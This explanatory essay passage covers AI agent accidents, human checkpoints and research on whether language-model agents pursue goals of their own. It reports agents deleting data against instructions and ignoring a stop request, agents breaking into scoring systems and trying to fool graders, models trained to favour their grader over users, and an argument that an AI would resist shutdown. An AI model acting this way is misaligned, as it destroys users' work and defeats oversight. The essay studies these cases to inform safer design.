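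Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described a similar accident in February 2026. She had asked an agent running on OpenClaw, a free personal-assistant program, to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval before doing anything. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction and began deleting emails in bulk. Yue messaged it from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer and stopped it there.

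Both people had required approval, but only in text that the model read. Nothing in the software prevented either agent from deleting data without approval. Reinserting the rule after each summary, as Chen did, might have helped Yue. But Lemkin's agent broke its rule without any known loss of text, so a permission that the software enforces is safer than a reminder. Yue's case also shows that a person watching an agent needs a quick way to stop it.

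Such accidents can interrupt development as well as cause data loss. After the break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery that agents had also compromised OpenAI's own research systems, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

### Where to put checkpoints

A checkpoint is a point in a run when a person reviews, approves or corrects the agent's work. Frequent checkpoints take up the reviewer's time, but infrequent ones let the agent build on mistakes. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

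A simple model shows how to balance these costs. Suppose each review takes *c* minutes and finds every error, the agent makes a serious error once every *m* minutes on average, and everything it does after an error is wasted until the next review. If reviews come every *T* minutes, an error typically occurs halfway between two of them and wastes *T*/2 minutes. The total cost per minute of agent work is then about

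*c*/*T* + *T*/(2*m*)

The first part is the cost of reviewing and the second is the cost of wasted work. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*cm*)

If a review takes ten minutes and an agent makes one serious error per eight hours of work, the best interval between reviews is √(2 × 10 × 480), or about 98 minutes. The table shows the average review time and wasted work over an eight-hour run. It counts no extra waste from a second error if the first has already spoiled the work.

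| Time between reviews | Minutes reviewing | Minutes of work wasted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 320 | 7 | 327 |
| 1 hour | 80 | 29 | 109 |
| 1 hour 36 minutes | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 55 | 95 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 102 | 122 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 177 | 187 |

Any interval from one to two hours works about equally well here. Because the number of reviews needed scales with the square root of the error rate, an agent that makes a quarter as many errors still needs half as many reviews.

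In the table, a minute of the agent's work is worth as much as a minute of the reviewer's. If the agent's time is worth only a tenth as much, the best interval grows to about five hours. Researchers who run many agents therefore have a good reason to let each one work for longer between reviews, provided that its mistakes waste only the agent's time. In practice, reviewing five hours of work would also take more than ten minutes, which favours an even longer interval.

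The assumption that every review finds every error is much less realistic, because people tend to stop reading requests after approving many of them, a problem called *approval fatigue*. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. Someone who approved one action a minute for that long would make 1,200 decisions.

Suppose a tired user approves something every five minutes, spends a minute on each approval, and has a 5% chance of noticing an existing error each time. Over eight hours, the user spends 96 minutes on approvals. The user needs 20 approvals on average to notice an error, so the error wastes about 98 minutes. The total is 194 minutes, about twice the total for five careful reviews, even though the user has made 96 decisions and may feel closely involved.

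Before an agent deletes something that can't be recovered, a person has to check the deletion, because a regular review an hour later comes too late. The check is worthwhile if the chance that the action is wrong, multiplied by the damage it would do, exceeds the effort of checking. If one deletion in 200 is wrong and a wrong one destroys 40 hours of work, the expected loss per deletion is 12 minutes, so a one-minute check is justified. For an edit that is wrong one time in 100 and takes five minutes to undo, the expected loss is three seconds, so the same check would take longer than the time it saves.

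This suggests asking for approval only before actions with lasting consequences. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A person who approved only those would see about eight requests per 1,000 actions and might still read each one. But the software would have to recognise such actions reliably, which is difficult because the same command can be harmless in a test database and disastrous in a live one. Replit's decision to separate the two avoids this problem, since an agent that can't reach the live data can't delete it, even if a tired person approves the command.

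## Does a model running in a loop have goals of its own?

Keeping an agent away from live data works whatever the agent is trying to do. Predicting what it will attempt without that barrier is harder, because that depends on its goals, and researchers disagree about whether a language model has any.

People in this dispute often conflate three claims: that an agent behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, that it keeps the goal when its prompt or role changes, and that it originated the goal, in the sense that no user or developer chose it. The evidence for goal-like behaviour is now strong. Agents take most of their goals from the prompt, but some tendencies carry over from one context to another. The best evidence that a model can acquire a goal nobody chose comes from recent work on training, and it concerns a single motive, which is to please whatever grades the model's work.

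### Tools that advise and agents that act

The dispute is older than language-model agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed the institute, a nonprofit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He objected that it assumed a very capable AI would be an agent maximising some quantity. Such an AI might instead be a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the decision to the driver.

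Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given the available data. A tool then explains *A* and its likely consequences to the user, while an agent carries out *A*. Karnofsky argued that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone, because neither of its instructions is to increase *P*. Programmers can choose the tool version whenever the calculation is a separate step, and he thought it was in nearly all software.

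Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that explaining a plan is itself an action, because a machine has to choose among possible explanations, perhaps by predicting their effect on the user. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine answers that death is certain and near, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which would remove the disease at no cost.

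This example applies only to a machine that chooses its answers for their effects, and Karnofsky's tool was supposed to report its calculation regardless of the effect. Another of Yudkowsky's objections is harder to answer. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, people may be unable to check that it will, so they have to trust the tool almost as much as they would an agent. He also noted that most software acts without human approval. A car's software adjusts the fuel mix, and trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could review them.

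The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents have an economic advantage because waiting for human approval makes a system slow. Agents can also become more capable, because a system that chooses which data to examine and which experiments to run learns more than one that takes its data as given. Even someone who only wants advice may therefore get better advice from an agent.

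Language models have confirmed parts of both positions. A chatbot without tools is close to what Karnofsky described, and it has proved useful for many things. But because the model only recommends actions, as he proposed, it is also easy to turn into an agent with a harness that executes those actions. A user can turn the agent back into a tool by requiring approval for every action, but experienced users of Claude Code often approve everything automatically, which reflects the pressure toward autonomy that Gwern predicted.

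### Characters and the model that plays them

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had in mind programs that maximise something. A language model first learns to predict text, and the pseudonymous researcher janus argued in *Simulators* (2022) that neither "tool" nor "agent" describes the result well. Janus compared a model such as GPT-3 to the laws of physics, which determine how a situation develops without aiming at any outcome. In janus's view, the model is a simulator and the characters in its text are simulated. The characters can have goals, but these reveal little about the model, because a good predictor can continue a story about a saint as well as one about a swindler.

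Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to chatbots, using the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may not have settled on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. On this view, the model likewise keeps many possible characters open, and the conversation gradually narrows them down.

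If the goal belongs to the role a model is playing, a new prompt should produce a new goal. The GPT and Gemini models in Menon and colleagues' trading experiments did switch goals when given a new prompt. The inherited drift also fits this explanation, since a model that reads another agent's trades has in effect been given a role to continue. Qwen3-235B kept its old goal, which is harder to explain this way unless its own earlier trades had defined the role more firmly than the prompt did.

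The role-play account gives little reason to think agents are safe. Shanahan and colleagues noted that a character's actions have real effects once it can send messages or spend money. For example, an agent playing a wronged shopkeeper could send a supplier a real threat. The account also fits best when a model has been trained only on prediction. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, regardless of which character the model was playing, and enough of it could leave a habit that shows up in every role.

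### Soares's argument from long tasks

By 2023 some people were treating language models as evidence against the old warnings, because the models were capable but didn't seem to want anything. Nate Soares, who led the Singularity Institute under its later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, replied that the models' lack of wants and their failure at long tasks were more or less the same fact. His argument runs as follows:

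1. Long tasks in the real world bring surprises that no plan can fully anticipate.
2. A system that drifts to a new target whenever it meets an obstacle won't reliably reach the target it began with.
3. A system that reliably completes such tasks must therefore keep finding new routes to the same outcome.
4. To bring about an outcome from many starting points, despite many obstacles, is to "want" it in a behavioural sense.
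5. So a system that succeeds at long tasks wants something in that sense.

Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, it would be useful to talk about its goals, though Soares made no claim about feelings.

He separately claimed, with less argument, that the system might not want what its developers trained it to achieve. Evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans came to want food, warmth and the admiration of friends, and they eventually invented contraception. An AI with the wrong goal would treat an attempt to shut it down as an obstacle to that goal.

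The first three steps are well supported. Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed its vending business over a late delivery, while the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem kept working after one of their statements turned out to be false. The steps also resemble Bratman's view of commitment, in which a person gives up a means that has failed but keeps pursuing the end.

A model that can find a way round each obstacle to *X* can usually do the same for the opposite of *X* if asked. Commenters on the post objected that people can control this kind of wanting by writing a different prompt, whereas the warning about shutdown requires a goal that survives a new prompt. Soares's definition of "want" covers both, so his argument can establish the weaker kind and appear to establish the stronger. A chess program has only the weaker kind, because it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays but does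 nothing to stop someone from ending the game.

Another objection is that a long project can be made of short decisions. A developer could train a model on how sensible each hour of its work looks to a reviewer, without rewarding the result six months later. The project might still succeed, much as a company can pursue a ten-year strategy while most of its employees only want to satisfy their managers. Defenders of Soares reply that the world is too unpredictable for a complete plan, so something has to keep reasoning as events unfold, and the combined system will pursue the outcome even if no part of it does. Both sides can be right, because the objection is about the model alone and the reply is about the model together with its harness.

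A later review posted under Soares's essay added that a system can want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that integrity can prevail when the two conflict. Gray Swan measured a low cheating rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, which gives this some support, but the agents that spent days trying to fool ExploitGym's scorer show the opposite outcome. Persistence has come with longer tasks, as Soares expected, but it has not determined which goal an agent pursues.

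### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Abel and colleagues (2025) argued in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring a system's agency requires first choosing a frame of reference, which includes where the system ends and which outcomes could count as its goals. If the system is only the language model, it is a function that turns text into more text. If it also includes the harness and the saved files, it can resume a task after three weeks. If the user is part of the system too, the goal obviously came from the user. The answer still isn't arbitrary, because within a given frame the behaviour either fits a goal or it doesn't.

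The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps them predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned his idea into a number. In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way or the other. The score is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming that the mouse is after the cheese, with whatever level of skill fits best, compared with guessing at random. If the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability *p*, the score for this single choice is

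ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always heads for it scores 0.69. A mouse that always flees the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its movements just as well. The score is lower when a goal is easy to reach, because reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. In a small grid world, enlarging the target area from one square to four lowered the score of the best possible route.

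If this score is based on a language model's own text, any model that always gives the same answer gets the maximum, because an observer can say its goal is to write that answer. The researcher has to choose an effect outside the model instead, such as whether a program's tests pass, and a poor choice can make a strongly goal-directed system look aimless. The score also applies only to the situations observed. A goal that predicts an agent's behaviour perfectly in one setting may not predict it in another, so a high score is evidence of goal-like behaviour but not of a goal that the agent keeps across settings.

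Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) went further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, concluding that no objective measure is possible. The mouse's run across the grid fits wanting this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. With a second mouse, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes infeasible. They are right that such a score measures the fit between a description and a system. But some descriptions fit better than others, and an experimenter can separate them by changing the situation, for example by offering the mouse bread. The trading experiments similarly created situations in which pursuing profit and pursuing low emissions meant choosing different stocks.

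### Do models use the abilities they have?

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these apart. They defined goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

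Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Its towers would average 15 centimetres if it chose at random and 18 if it made full use of its abilities. If they actually average 17, it scores two-thirds. A model that is bad at stacking blocks can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

It is difficult to estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities. The researchers did this by testing each ability separately. The study had four main tasks. In the block task, the blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement was off by about 10%, so a model had to measure a block several times to be sure of its height. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a single block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower it would have built if it had judged every block that accurately and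 picked the two that seemed tallest.

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Do the same, then build the towers, despite random slips and irrelevant text |
| Combined | Measure the blocks first, then plan and build |

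The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks and running each setting 30 times. Most models did not make full use of their abilities on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Models in Schmied and colleagues' button game had also failed to act on their own reasoning.

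Gemini 2.0 Flash did only slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told its answer didn't matter. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that each model puts a fairly stable level of effort into whatever it is asked to do. That is evidence of a lasting trait, but it doesn't show that a model has goals of its own.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that a low score could have another cause. Developers train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that aim. The test covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can't distinguish a model with little drive from one with a competing motive. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

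In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b walk through mazes to a marked square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model completed the intermediate goal of fetching the key and reached the square every time. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference to its performance.

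The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key. Keys usually matter in games, and the model may have learned to go and get them. That explanation assumes less than saying the agent wanted keys, which an observer who saw only the detours might conclude.

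Arghal and colleagues trained small programs to read the agent's internal activity. From this they recovered a rough map of the maze that included the positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. Researchers can use the map to tell a mistaken belief from a missing goal, because a wrong turn in the real maze may be a sensible move on the agent's inaccurate map. The map is also better evidence that the agent was pursuing a goal than its behaviour alone, though it comes from one small model that could see the whole maze.

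### Are agents' errors random or systematic?

An agent that pursued the wrong goal would go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore studied whether models' errors are consistent. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers called the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average. In their coding tasks, each software test counted as 1 if the agent's program passed and 0 if it failed. If an agent passes a test with probability *p*, the total error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the incoherence for that test is *p*.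 A test the agent always fails has an incoherence of 0, and one it fails one time in ten has an incoherence of 0.9.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks ranged from science questions to software repairs. Errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The pattern held when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate, so the extra reasoning that harder questions need can't fully explain it.

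Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make more random errors on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduced the randomness, but an agent can't do this with actions it can't undo, such as sending an email.

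Hägele and colleagues concluded that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their measurements support part of this conclusion. They are good evidence that longer reasoning does not automatically make a model more single-minded, but weaker evidence about goals, because the study compared separate attempts and an agent can be consistent within each one. If an agent rigs the tests in one run out of ten, its behaviour counts as mostly variance, even if it cheats skilfully in that run. On the role-play view, we should expect agents like this, which follow one character's aims throughout a run.

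Bias isn't a sign of a hidden goal either, since a model that can't solve a problem also fails it every time. GPT-5 consistently failed some of METR's tasks, and nobody would infer that it wanted to fail. The researchers also chose tasks in which the training goal and the intended goal were unlikely to differ. Where the two goals do differ, the researchers expect bias to dominate as models improve. The attack on Hugging Face looks like such a case, since many of the agents had the same aim of learning about the scorer.

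### What agents do without a task

If an agent had goals that didn't depend on the prompt, they might appear when the prompt sets none. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider tested this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025). He ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google in a loop with lasting memory and the ability to give themselves feedback, but no assigned task. In each of the 18 runs, the agent either set up projects and worked on them over many cycles, designed investigations of its own thinking, or wrote at length about its own nature.

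What the agents chose to do depended heavily on the model, and some models did the same thing in every run. This tendency persists without a goal in the prompt and must come from training, since the agents otherwise had the same set-up. Three runs per model are too few to show how stable it is. The loop also required the agents to keep producing something, so they could not choose to do nothing. And a model asked to continue as an AI with free time can draw on many stories about what such an AI does. A person left alone with a notebook might also start a project but, unlike the agents, would probably still care about it the next day without first reading about it.

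### Motives that training can instil

Reinforcement learning could produce a more lasting motive. A model in training gets its reward from a grader, usually a program or another model. Scoring well with the grader and doing what the user wants nearly always require the same behaviour, so the results of training can't show which one the model has learned to pursue. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception and similar risks, worked with OpenAI on a way to tell the two motives apart.

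In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which side it took. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

This is stronger evidence of a lasting motive than the other experiments. The researchers chose what the grader would reward, so the models had to apply a general preference to a new case rather than repeat a particular behaviour from training. It also fits the Hugging Face attackers' interest in their scorer. But it comes from one training run, and because the models had no safety training, it can't show how often released models behave this way.

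*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), by researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if training consists of 100 kinds of task in equal shares, a trick that suits only one kind can help in 1% of attempts, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. With only one kind of task, both would help equally often.

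Developers vary training environments so that models can handle unfamiliar work. Reward seeking would be an awkward side effect, but it isn't inevitable. Doing what the user asked also works across environments, and it should generalize just as well wherever graders reliably reward it. Seeking reward has an advantage only where graders reward something the user didn't ask for, such as a cheat that passes the test. Better graders would therefore weaken the motive to seek reward as well as catch cheating.

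Whether such a motive is the model's own depends on what counts as originating a goal. A goal produced by training can still count, since human goals also have causes, in evolution and upbringing. By one standard, a goal belongs to a system if no user or designer chose it. A model that serves its grader at its users' expense would then have a goal of its own, much as Soares's comparison with evolution suggests. A stricter standard would require the system to consider what is worth pursuing and commit to the answer. Neither a model's favouring its grader nor the projects of Szeider's idle agents are good evidence of that.
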